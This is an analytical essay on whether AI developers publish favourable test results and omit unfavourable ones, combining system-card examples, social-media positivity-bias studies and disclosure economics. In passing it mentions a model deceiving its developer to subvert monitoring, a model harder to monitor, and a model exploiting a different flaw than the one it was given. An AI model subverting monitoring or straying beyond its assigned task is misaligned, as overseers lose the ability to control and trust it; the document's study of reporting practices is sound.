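# Do AI Developers Publish Good Results and Leave Out Bad Ones? What Social Media Research Predicts and What the Record Shows

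## The question and the documents it concerns

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. In a hypothetical case, a developer compares its new model with the old one on 15 tests. The new model scores higher on six, by 8 points on average, the same on four, and lower on five, by 6 points on average. The developer publishes only the six higher scores. Every published number is true, and anyone who repeats those six tests will get the same results, but a reader will think the model improved by about 8 points when the average gain over all 15 tests is 1.2.

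When people post about their own lives, they tend to share favourable things rather than unfavourable ones, which researchers call positivity bias. The same may not be true of AI developers, because a company has customers, competitors, lawyers and regulators. According to a well-known argument in economics called unraveling, nearly every firm will disclose, because readers take silence as a bad sign. To find out whether developers publish good results and leave out bad ones, we have to start with the documents they have published.

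### What a developer publishes around a release

The launch announcement is the blog post or press release that presents a new model to the public. The developer writes it for prospective customers, programmers who might build on the model, and the press. Most of its numbers come from benchmarks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, use "evaluation" for any systematic assessment of how a model behaves, and "benchmark" for a standard set of tasks and scoring rules that lets people compare models with one another and over time. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks.

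The system card, which some developers call a model card, is the longer document released with a model, and it covers both capability and safety tests. The developer also writes this document, often with material from outside testers. Its readers are researchers, policymakers and organisations deciding whether to adopt the model, and Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues note that they commonly rely on the published results instead of running their own tests. A system card has much more room for qualifications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the 100% on ExploitBench but warns that the model's exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated it. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that to get in.

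OpenAI also published a one-page *Safety overview* (2026) on the same day, with seven points and a link to the full card. Even in this short document, the fifth point is that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. System cards also change after release. Within four weeks, OpenAI had corrected this one's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, removed a chart it thought confusing, and added appendices on other products. Anyone counting a developer's disclosures therefore has to say which version they counted.

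A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how dangerous its models are. It covers the developer's models together and isn't tied to a release. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes one every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then approve it and send it to the board. At least 200 employees receive the full text, while the public gets a version that may be redacted. Anthropic commits to acknowledging every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. The table of contents of its first risk report under this policy has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted".

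These documents refer to one another. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for the discussion. A result missing from one document may well be in another, so a count based on announcements alone would record some results as omitted when they were published elsewhere.

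Incident reports describe something that went wrong, in testing or in use. A company may publish its own account, but some incident reports go only to the government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the policy archive AGORA) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and includes, for instance, loss of control of a model that causes injury or death. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test built to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic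 risk.

Developers submit these reports confidentially through a portal described on the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the act exempts them from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. An incident can therefore be missing from the public record even if the developer reported it fully and on time. The act also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

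### Who ran the test, and on what

A developer's test of its own model is a first-party evaluation, and someone else's test of that model is a third-party evaluation. When a company tests its own model alongside a rival's, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues class the result for the company's model as first-party and the result for the rival's as third-party. Some cases are mixed, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for recording AI test results, also uses the label "collaborative".

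The developer, rather than the tester, may publish the results of a third-party test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI's system card includes an account of the results. For the question of what developers leave out, who decided whether to publish a result matters more than who ran the test.

Safety tests also differ in whether they examine a model before or after the developer adds mitigations, which are safeguards such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests or a separate program that blocks them. Pre-mitigation tests are meant to show what a malicious user could do with the model if the safeguards failed, while post-mitigation tests are closer to what an ordinary user meets. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives results for some biology tests from a "helpful-only" version of the model, because it has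 trained the released version to refuse in those areas. On one of them, a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, against a warning threshold of 0.75. By contrast, OpenAI ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that group switched on. Its jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, fall in between, because they use the model after its refusal training but without the extra filters that surround it in the product.

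Whether a result is good or bad can depend on who is reading it. OpenAI's launch announcement presents the model's 100% score on ExploitBench as a selling point. The system card, published the same day, includes the score in the chapter explaining why OpenAI judged the model to have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, which calls for stronger protections. A high score may please a customer and alarm a regulator, so anyone claiming that a developer hides bad results has to say for whom they are bad.

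### Selection, exaggeration and three claims to test

Selection is publishing some true results and leaving out others. Exaggeration is presenting a result as better than it was, for example by publishing a score that a fair re-test does not reproduce. The developer in the invented case selected results but did not exaggerate them.

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, draws this distinction. It treats the choice of benchmarks and the choice of test conditions as separate tricks, and finds both in OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-4o model that year. OpenAI showed six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for a competing model. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, which would suggest selective reporting, but he could not say. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, OpenAI reported a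 score of 88.7% for GPT-4o when prompted to reason step by step, and compared it with scores that other models got without such prompting. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same method as the others, so the comparison made its lead look 1.5 points larger. Both figures are real, and OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompting. Chan thought that specific numbers in such announcements are almost always correct, and that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, since it is hard to know how well a model performs.

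Best-of-N reporting, in which a developer tests N versions or runs and publishes only the highest score, involves both selection and exaggeration. Suppose a model's scores on a benchmark average 70, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 73. The developer did obtain a 73, so this is selection among true results, but it is also exaggeration because someone who runs the test once should expect 70. A milder version can arise without repeated runs. If a developer picks the six best scores out of 15, some of the six are probably there partly by luck and will tend to fall a little on a re-test. A gap between a published score and a re-test therefore does not prove that anyone inflated the result of the test itself.

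The broad suspicion that developers publish the good and leave out the bad comes apart into three claims, and they need different evidence.

1. *Published results are better than the results obtained.* Testing this takes the unpublished results as well as the published ones.
2. *Published numbers are higher than fair re-tests give.* An outsider can test this by running the same benchmark on the same model under the same conditions. The catch is in the word "same", because developers go on changing models after release. OpenAI cautions in its system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.
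3. *Developers leave out failures and incidents more often than successes.* Here the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the developer, such as a court file, a former employee or an outside tester, and one then checks whether the developer had published the same thing. These channels mostly turn up bad news. Few journalists go looking for a success that a company forgot to mention, so the other half of the comparison is usually thin.

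One of these claims can be true while another is false. In the invented case, the first is true and the second is false. The reverse would hold if a developer ran all 15 tests under flattering conditions and published every result. A company could also be scrupulous about its benchmark scores but say nothing about what went wrong after release.

### Why a missing result is hard to read

The first claim is the closest to what people usually mean, and it is the hardest to test, because doing so requires a list of every evaluation a developer ran on a model, published or not. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, think the benchmarks in launch announcements are unlikely to match a developer's full internal set, and call them a "curated subset". That is very plausible, but it doesn't show whether the selection favors good results,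 and Reuel, Chim and colleagues describe the gaps in what developers report as "extremely difficult to define".

If a system card contains nine good results and one bad one, the developer may have obtained exactly those results and published them all, or it may have obtained nine of each and held back eight of the bad ones. The ratio of good to bad results in print equals the ratio the developer obtained, multiplied by the share of good results it published and divided by the share of bad results it published. A reader sees only the ratio in print, so they cannot work out either the ratio obtained or how selectively the developer published, however many system cards they collect.

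Outsiders can recover part of the list by running public benchmarks that the developer did not mention, or by noticing that a test in last year's system card is missing from this year's. Neither method can reveal a private test that the developer built and never mentioned. Even when a result is known to be missing, there are three possible causes.

The developer may never have run the test. Tests cost money, and they can stop being useful. OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to planted instructions from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models score near the maximum on them. It retired a protein-binding test partly because a label in the test environment revealed how many of the five candidates in each question were correct. OpenAI explained both decisions and published the final scores for the protein test. Without these explanations, a reader comparing the old card with the new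 one would not know why the tests had disappeared.

The developer may also have run the test and withheld the result because it looked bad, like the person who posts about the holiday but not the quarrel. The first claim is about this possibility.

The last possibility is that the developer withheld the result for security or legal reasons. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task could be dangerous to publish. The Californian act, in AGORA's text, lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic lists similar reasons and adds personal privacy and contracts with third parties.

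The causes can overlap. A developer that expects a bad result can decide not to run the test, so there is no result to withhold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, aptly groups avoiding tests with withholding results in the phrase "selective testing or disclosure practices." An embarrassing result may also contain a genuine trade secret, in which case the legal reason for withholding it is true but may not be the developer's motive. Outsiders can see only whether a gap is marked, which doesn't establish why the developer left the material out. Somebody independent has to read the unredacted report to judge that. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who do this and state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. It requires such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model above a high capability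 threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

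## What studies of social media posting found

Much of the talk about people posting the good and leaving out the bad draws on two pieces of research, neither of which involved counting posts. One was about feelings that people hide from each other in everyday life, and the other was about how true to themselves people feel online.

### Hidden feelings and authentic profiles

*Misery has more company than people think* (Jordan, Monin and colleagues, 2011) reports four psychology studies that grew out of Alexander Jordan's dissertation at Stanford. According to Medical Xpress (2010), Jordan had noticed that some friends felt disappointed with their own lives after looking at other people's on Facebook. He wondered whether people generally think others are more cheerful than they are.

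In the first study, participants said that their negative emotions were more private or hidden than their positive ones. A second group then estimated how many of their peers had been through the common experiences that the first group had described, and guessed too low for the negative experiences but not for the positive ones. In the third study, people underestimated the negative emotions of even peers they knew well, and overestimated the positive ones. This error was partly associated with how much more those peers said they suppressed negative feelings than positive ones. The last study found that people who gave low estimates of others' negative experiences were lonelier, brooded more and were less satisfied with life. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may hear less about other people's troubles.

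"Private or hidden" emotions include some that people deliberately conceal and some that others simply don't see. Someone can cry alone at home without having decided to conceal anything, while someone who smiles through a dinner after a bad day is hiding how they feel. In both cases, friends see less misery than there is. Similarly, a missing test result may or may not reflect a decision to withhold it.

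The result has partly held up. Ip and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting the mis-estimation of others' emotions*, registered a plan to repeat two of the four studies, the one on estimating peers' experiences and the one on loneliness. *The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025) reports a preregistered replication of the same two, which found that people underestimate how common others' emotions are but overestimate how intense they are. Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Overestimation of other's emotions*, also found that people overestimate intensity, in seven studies with 2,866 participants. People therefore seem to miss how many others are having a hard time, but it would be wrong to say that they see everyone else's life as calmer than it is.

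Jordan's studies are better evidence about how people read posts than about what they post. People know they hide their own bad days, but they don't fully allow for others doing the same. This matters for the unraveling argument, which depends on readers taking silence as a bad sign.

The term "positivity bias" in this field comes from Reinecke and Trepte (2014), in *Authenticity and Well-being on Social Network Sites*. They surveyed 374 German social media users twice, six months apart, in 2010 and 2011. The participants were self-selected, so they may not resemble users in general. Each participant listed five adjectives describing how they presented themselves in their profile, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each adjective described who they really were. The average rating was their authenticity score.

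Reinecke and Trepte found that people who scored higher on authenticity were slightly happier. Authenticity had a correlation of 0.19 with positive feelings and a negative correlation of similar size with negative feelings. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people. Authenticity at the start also predicted feelings six months later, after allowing for how people had felt at the start. A difference of one standard deviation in authenticity predicted a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation in later positive feelings. People who were happier at the start also became a little more authentic, so the influence seemed to run both ways.

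Reinecke and Trepte proposed the positivity bias to explain these results. They suggested that people show positive forms of authenticity more often on social networks and get more encouragement for them, so a cheerful person can be sincere there more easily than an unhappy one. This is plausible, but they did not measure the bias. Low mood might also make people feel less genuine both online and offline, which would produce much the same correlations.

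An authenticity score also can't detect selection. Suppose someone lists "sociable, funny, active, curious, warm" and truthfully gives each a 5. They get the highest possible score, even if "anxious" and "in debt" would be equally accurate and appear nowhere on the profile. The developer in the invented case, who published six true scores out of 15, is in the same position. Kreling, Meier and Reinecke (2022), in *Feeling authentic on social media*, found that Instagram users rated both their permanent posts and their temporary "stories" as highly authentic. Those ratings may well be accurate even if the users leave out most of their bad weeks.

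### Choosing the event and improving the story

For ten years, researchers used "positivity bias" for two kinds of behaviour without much effort to separate them. Karhulahti (2024), in *Social media positivity bias*, distinguished the two while handling the peer review of a planned experiment. People might post more of their good experiences and fewer of their bad ones, which this report calls selection. Or they might describe any experience, good or bad, as better than it was, which this report calls exaggeration.

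Posting only good events and making events sound better than they were can produce similar-looking profiles. Suppose a person has ten notable events in a month, six good and four bad. On a scale from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive), each good event rates 2 and each bad one −2, so the month averages 0.4. If the person posts only the six good events and describes them accurately, the posts average 2. If they post all ten and make each sound one point better, the posts average 1.4. Both profiles look cheerful to a follower. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what happened that month and whether the posts match it.

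Karhulahti also pointed out that exaggeration can look like positivity bias. People might make good events sound better and bad events sound worse, perhaps to get attention. In the example, moving every event one point further from zero would raise the average from 0.4 to 0.6, because there were more good events than bad ones. A slight rise in the average is therefore weak evidence that people are trying to look good.

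Social media posting is not a perfect match for AI reporting. People can be selective within a single story, making a holiday sound better by leaving out the lost luggage. Similarly, a real benchmark score can make a model look better than it is if the test conditions were favourable.

### One event, told to friends and told online

Masciantonio, Heiser and Cherbonnier (2025) reported the planned experiment in *Unveiling the Positivity Bias on Social Media*. The paper is a registered report, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and methods and accepted the paper in principle before the researchers collected any data. A finding of no difference therefore had a good chance of being published.

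The researchers began with a pilot study of 279 university students, most of them women. Each student wrote up to five lines about an event from their own past. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to Facebook, Instagram or Twitter/X and asked them to write about the event again as if sharing it there. Three coders scored every text from −3 to 3. The first versions averaged 0.46 and the social media versions 0.82, a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The rise was 0.57 points for Instagram, 0.29 for X and 0.16 for Facebook, but the differences between pairs of platforms were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The scores also varied less in the social media versions, whereas exaggeration in both directions should have made them vary more.

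This looks like a positivity bias, but only the second text was written for an audience. The first was a plain summary. The students might have made the story just as positive for friends in a café. Masciantonio and colleagues noticed this problem and changed the comparison for the main study.

The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit adults who posted or commented on all three platforms at least once a month. After removing people who had not followed the instructions, they had 312 participants, with an average age of 31 and roughly equal numbers of men and women. Most worked full-time. Each participant recalled a personal event, wrote down what they would say if telling a group of friends in person, and wrote a post about it for one of the three platforms. They could also describe a picture to go with the post. The researchers counted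 words and emoji, and three coders again scored the texts.

The versions for friends and for social media were almost equally positive. The difference between them was not significant (p = 0.98; researchers usually require a value below 0.05). Masciantonio and colleagues also found no significant difference when they looked only at participants who said they would be willing to share what they had written. In an unplanned analysis of the pictures, they found a difference between the two versions, but it was tiny and only just significant (p = 0.044).

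This null result does not rule out a small effect. The researchers chose a sample large enough to give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.21, a size taken from earlier research on how much people disclose online and face to face. That is nearly twice the effect in the pilot, so the study was not designed to detect one as small as the pilot's. Still, the estimated difference was close to zero, which is hard to attribute to chance in a modest sample. The researchers also tried an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, but withdrew it because no suitable version existed for their design. Marcel Martončik, one of the reviewers quoted in Karhulahti (2025), *Social media positivity bias, or just positivity bias?*, concluded that "the absence of an effect cannot be conclusively confirmed".

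The review also found a small omission. In their plan, the researchers had promised to train new coders if agreement between the original ones fell below 0.75. The draft with the results reported an agreement of exactly 0.75 but left out the threshold. Karhulahti noticed this by comparing the two versions and asked the researchers to restore the passage. There is no sign that anyone meant to hide anything, since the coders had met the threshold, but a reader with only the final draft would not have known that there was one.

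Masciantonio and colleagues found no significant evidence that writing for X made people more negative, although their abstract reports that messages posted on X were significantly more negative than those on Facebook and Instagram (p = 0.003). That comparison averaged each participant's two texts, including the one written for friends. If writing for X had made people more negative, the gap between the two texts should have been different in the X group, but it was not significantly different (p = 0.65). The people assigned to X may just have happened to recall less cheerful events. Under the registered plan, the hypothesis depended on the gap between the two texts. The paper's summary table marks the hypothesis as disconfirmed, but its discussion treats it as supported.

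The pilot also suggests that X is different. Students said that the people who influence them expect mostly positive content on Instagram, somewhat less positive content on Facebook and the least positive on X. When asked which platform would suit the event they had described, 71% of students with a positive event chose Instagram. For negative events, 46% chose X and 45% chose Instagram. So people may deal with bad news by choosing where to post it, as well as by leaving it out or softening it. Someone who studied only Instagram would count some bad news posted on X as missing, just as someone who read only launch announcements would miss what a developer had put in the system card.

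Masciantonio and colleagues suggest that positivity bias on social media may be ordinary positive self-presentation, which people also practise face to face. They caution that their design may have removed a real difference between the two settings, because participants typed both versions at leisure, whereas people in conversation can't edit what they have already said.

If their suggestion is right, the comparison with AI developers is a little less far-fetched. A bias that appears whenever people describe themselves to an audience whose opinion matters could also turn up in a system card, whereas one that came from likes, filters and follower counts would give no reason to expect that. The evidence is indirect, though. The pilot compared a plain summary with a post, and the main study compared a post with a story for friends. Neither compared the plain summary with the story for friends,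 which would show whether an audience of friends is enough to make the account more positive.

### The events people keep back

The experiment tested only exaggeration. Every participant had to write a post, so none could stay silent, which is the behavior the first claim about AI developers concerns. If the person in the earlier example, who posts six good events and hides four bad ones, were asked to describe one event twice, they would describe it accurately both times, and the researchers would find no bias. The instructions also asked participants to choose an event that was not too painful. This was a sensible protection, but it excluded the events that people are probably most reluctant to post.

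Selection may also happen before anyone thinks about posting. In the review of the plan, Karhulahti observed that most people post a picture they already have, which they took because the food or the cat looked nice, rather than searching their memories for something to put on Instagram. Few people photograph an argument, so there is usually no picture of it to post. Similarly, a developer has no result to publish from a test it never ran.

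Counting the emotions in real posts does not show whether people selectively share good news either, because the balance depends on what happened to them as well as on what they chose to share. Masciantonio and colleagues cite several studies that found more positive than negative emotion in social media content, but people's lives may contain more good events than bad ones, or more that seem worth mentioning. System cards present the same difficulty, though with individuals a researcher could at least ask people to keep a diary and compare it with their posts.

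*He Said, She Said* (Carbone and colleagues, 2023) took a more direct approach and asked people what they would be willing to tell. Men and women were about equally willing to share positive information about themselves, but men were less willing than women to share negative information. A gap in what people disclose can therefore come almost entirely from negative information. This does not conflict with the experiment on the three platforms, where women's texts were somewhat more positive than men's (0.99 against 0.73). That experiment measured how positively people told a story they had agreed to tell, not whether they would tell a bad one at all.

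In *The Online Authenticity Paradox*, Haimson and colleagues (2021) interviewed social media users who had been through major life changes. Many wanted to be authentic online, which they thought meant sharing hard experiences as well as good ones. But they found the hard ones too difficult to share, or sharing them too harmful to themselves, particularly when the experience carried a stigma. Their silence did not mean they thought the experience unimportant or wanted to mislead anyone.

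People share plenty of bad news when it concerns somebody else. *Too Positive to Be Tweeted?*, by Masciantonio and Bourguignon, notes that studies of the emotions in posts cast doubt on whether the positivity bias applies to Twitter at all. One likely reason is that people use Twitter more for information than for talking about themselves, and much of what circulates there is about politicians, companies and disasters. The bias concerns what people post about themselves, so if AI developers have a similar one, it should appear in what they publish about their own models and not in what they publish about a competitor's.

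These studies support the claim that many people are more reluctant to reveal bad things about themselves than good ones, and that those around them don't fully allow for this. Most of the evidence comes from what people told researchers about their feelings, their profiles and what they would share, and even the registered experiment used imagined posts. Nobody in this research was writing on behalf of an organisation. Many people draft, review and approve each of Anthropic's risk reports, and they aren't writing about their own lives. A company that holds back a poor result may do so for commercial or legal reasons that don't apply to a student's Facebook profile.

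## Why a firm would withhold bad results: the economic theory

Economists who study disclosure usually leave feelings out of their models and assume that a firm publishes a result if doing so gives readers a better opinion of its product than silence would. Readers' opinion of a silent firm depends on which firms they expect to be silent. In the simplest case, this leads almost every firm to publish, even if its result is unflattering.

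### How unraveling works

Suppose a developer has run a safety test, and readers know this but don't know the score. The score is equally likely to be 25, 50, 75 or 100, and higher is better. The developer can publish the true score or say nothing.

If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 62.5, a developer that scored 75 or 100 gains by publishing. Only developers with 25 or 50 then stay silent, and readers who work this out will assume that a silent developer scored 37.5 on average. Now a developer with 50 also gains by publishing. That leaves only those with 25, so readers take silence to mean 25, and a developer with that score gains nothing by hiding it. Readers end up knowing every developer's score, although no one was forced to publish. A developer with 50 that follows this reasoning will publish straight away, without waiting for the higher scorers to go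 first.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and customers know that the seller has counted them. If he says there are at least six, customers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller is a monopolist who sells to each customer only once, so the argument doesn't depend on competition or on customers learning from experience.

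Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything concealed is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that would affect the purchase.

The argument needs all of these assumptions:

1. Readers know that the developer has a result.
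2. The developer can't publish a false result, because readers can check it or the law punishes lying.
3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. Readers notice when a result is missing and assume the worst.
5. Everyone agrees on which results are good.
6. The developer wants only to raise readers' present opinion of its product.

Milgrom acknowledged that this assumption is demanding. The buyer in his model can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", but no reader of a system card can verify that the developer has done so.

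The fourth assumption is doubtful too. People in Jordan's studies did not fully allow for the bad days their friends kept hidden, and economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether buyers are more suspicious. Readers also can't suspect a firm of hiding results from a test they have never heard of. Grossman saw this problem with houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about, and he thought a disclosure law might help there. The fifth assumption fails for results like GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which is good news to some readers and bad news to others.

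A score on a public benchmark fits the second assumption fairly well, but a general claim that a model is safe does not. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can check because "best" has no clear meaning. He argued that a warranty can replace disclosure where checking is too hard. A seller who knows that a product is reliable can promise to pay if it breaks, and customers will be wary of one who promises less. An AI developer could similarly signal that its model is safe by accepting liability for certain harms, without publishing any test results.

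### When publishing has a cost

Real markets often unravel only partly. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier foods tend to use and makers of less healthy ones often don't. The paper's authors expect the same in AI, where suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and say less about limitations and safety risks. They infer this from other markets, not from a count of what AI developers leave out.

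One explanation is that disclosure is costly. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, part of a course at Stanford, sets out the standard model, which Verrecchia published in 1983. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing any score costs the developer as much as a 10-point drop in readers' opinion. A developer that scores 20 and publishes is left with 10. If it stays silent along with everyone who scored lower, readers assume it has the group's average score, which is also 10. Developers therefore publish only if they score above 20. In this example the threshold is always twice the cost, so nobody publishes if the cost reaches 50.

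Publishing costs the firm the same whatever the score, but the firm withholds only low scores. A developer can therefore give a true reason for withholding a result even though the decision depended on the score. Suppose a company says truthfully that publishing a result would reveal something useful to its rivals. Publishing a better result would have revealed just as much, but the company would have published it anyway.

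*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how outside evaluators hosted by a developer could make their findings public. It describes a rule for what the developer could redact, drawing on a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The developer could redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

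A firm may also withhold a good result because publishing it would do harm, so a missing result may be an unusually good one. Smith distinguishes between news that is good only for the firm, such as a private cut in its production costs, and news that is also good for its competitors, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. A firm has reason to publish the first kind and keep quiet about the second. Smith also notes that in a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, where good news may provoke a damaging response from someone else, the firm discloses only middling results in some equilibria. For this reason, an AI developer may say nothing when it finds that a cheap new training method works very well. Similarly, the better a model is at a dangerous biological task, the more harm a detailed account of the test might do.

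### When readers do not know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when disclosing it wouldn't harm the business. For example, disclosing a forecast of annual earnings would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. Smith's explanation, drawn from this work, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information to disclose.

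In the example with four scores, suppose that half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove it, and that their models are as good on average as the rest. Readers can't tell these developers from the ones withholding a 25 or a 50, so readers who understand this will assume that a silent developer's model would score about 54 on average. A developer with a 50 had to publish it under unraveling, but now looks better by withholding it. Developers with a 75 or a 100 still publish.

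A version with a continuous range of results shows how much depends on the size of the doubt. Let the result be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the true mean is 0.5. Let q be the probability that the developer has a result, and suppose it withholds anything below a threshold t. When readers see nothing, there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − q the developer has no result, and readers expect 0.5. With probability qt it has one below t, and the average of those is t/2. Weighting the two gives

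value of silence = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this value has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

The published results are spread evenly between t and 1, so their mean is (1 + t)/2. The share of silent developers that are hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − q).

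| Chance that the developer has a result (q) | Threshold (t) | Mean published result | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 90% |

Because results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, t is also the share of results that developers withhold. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that share falls from 41% to 24%, and silence becomes more suspicious because fewer of the silent developers have an innocent explanation. Even when readers are 99% sure that a result exists, developers still withhold the worst 9% of results.

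Readers who understand the model judge developers correctly on average, because they know that published results are better than typical ones and rate silent developers lower. At q = 0.5, someone who simply averages the published numbers would put the field at 0.71, when the true average is 0.5. Readers also underrate developers that really have no result. They rate these developers at 0.41, although their expected result is 0.5, and give the same rating to a developer hiding a 0.1.

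Telling readers which tests a developer has run therefore reduces withholding, even if nobody requires the developer to publish the scores. If readers know that a test took place, q is 1 for that test and the unraveling argument applies again. If they know that it didn't, they have no reason to mark the developer down. Readers could tell which case applies from a full list of tests or from registration, meaning a public record made before the result is known.

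The model also suggests where to look for missing results. Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, whose trials produce results at times investors can't predict, better than it suits earnings forecasts, since a firm always knows something about its own earnings. A large AI developer almost certainly knows how its new model does on the best-known coding benchmarks, so if a score is missing, either it was poor or publishing it would have hurt the developer in some other way. A reader can infer much less from a missing result on an unusual safety test that few companies run.

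However, Smith shows that if results follow a bell curve, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the curve's average or spread, so the model gives no reason to expect better developers to be more open. Readers already expect more of a company known to be ahead, so a result that would look good for a weaker company may disappoint them. If leading developers do publish a larger share of their results, the reason must lie outside this model.

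The argument also depends heavily on treating q as fixed, but developers choose which tests to run. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a firm that decides what evidence to gather and pays more for finer evidence. The firm would often like to promise to gather none. If nobody can see whether it tests, the promise isn't credible, because the firm will be tempted to test in secret and publish good results. Readers benefit from that temptation. If testing is visible, the firm can commit to not testing, and readers may learn less. A public list of tests could therefore reduce withholding but also give developers a reason to run fewer tests, unless someone requires certain tests or runs them independently.

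Outside testing can also draw out a result that a developer was hiding. Suppose a developer withholds a score of 0.3 because it is below the threshold of 0.41. An outsider then publishes a discouraging test, and readers' estimate falls to 0.2. The developer now gains by publishing its 0.3, but doing so may reveal that it had the score all along. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that outsiders can detect withholding when managers respond to bad news from elsewhere with information showing that things are less bad than people feared. Readers would also need to know the date of the developer's test, since it might have run a new one in reply.

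The threat of outside tests can also bring out bad news before the tests take place. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) models a decision-maker who relies on reports from an agent who would rather hide bad news. The decision-maker can get the agent to disclose everything by making later tests depend on whether the earlier news was good or bad for the agent. This requires more testing than the paper's baseline policy.

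### Choosing among many tests

Developers run many tests, and a launch announcement has room for only a few of them. Milgrom also considered a similar case, in which a salesman has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst one shown.

For example, suppose a developer has 15 independent results, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishes the best six. Those six will average about 0.78. The lowest of them will be about 0.63, so a reader who knows there were 15 results can estimate that the nine unpublished ones average about half that, or 0.31, and that all 15 average about 0.5. Publishing only the best results needn't mislead this reader, but a reader who thinks there were only six results will believe the average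 is 0.78.

The argument then depends on the buyer knowing N. Milgrom suggested treating N as a number the buyer can't verify, but left that for others. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), readers see an extra experiment only if the sender discloses its outcome, so they don't know how many there were. In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023), the sender chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the earlier ones. The sender can prove that any single result is real, but not that it has disclosed everything. A developer that keeps adjusting its test set-up until it gets a score it likes is in much the same position.

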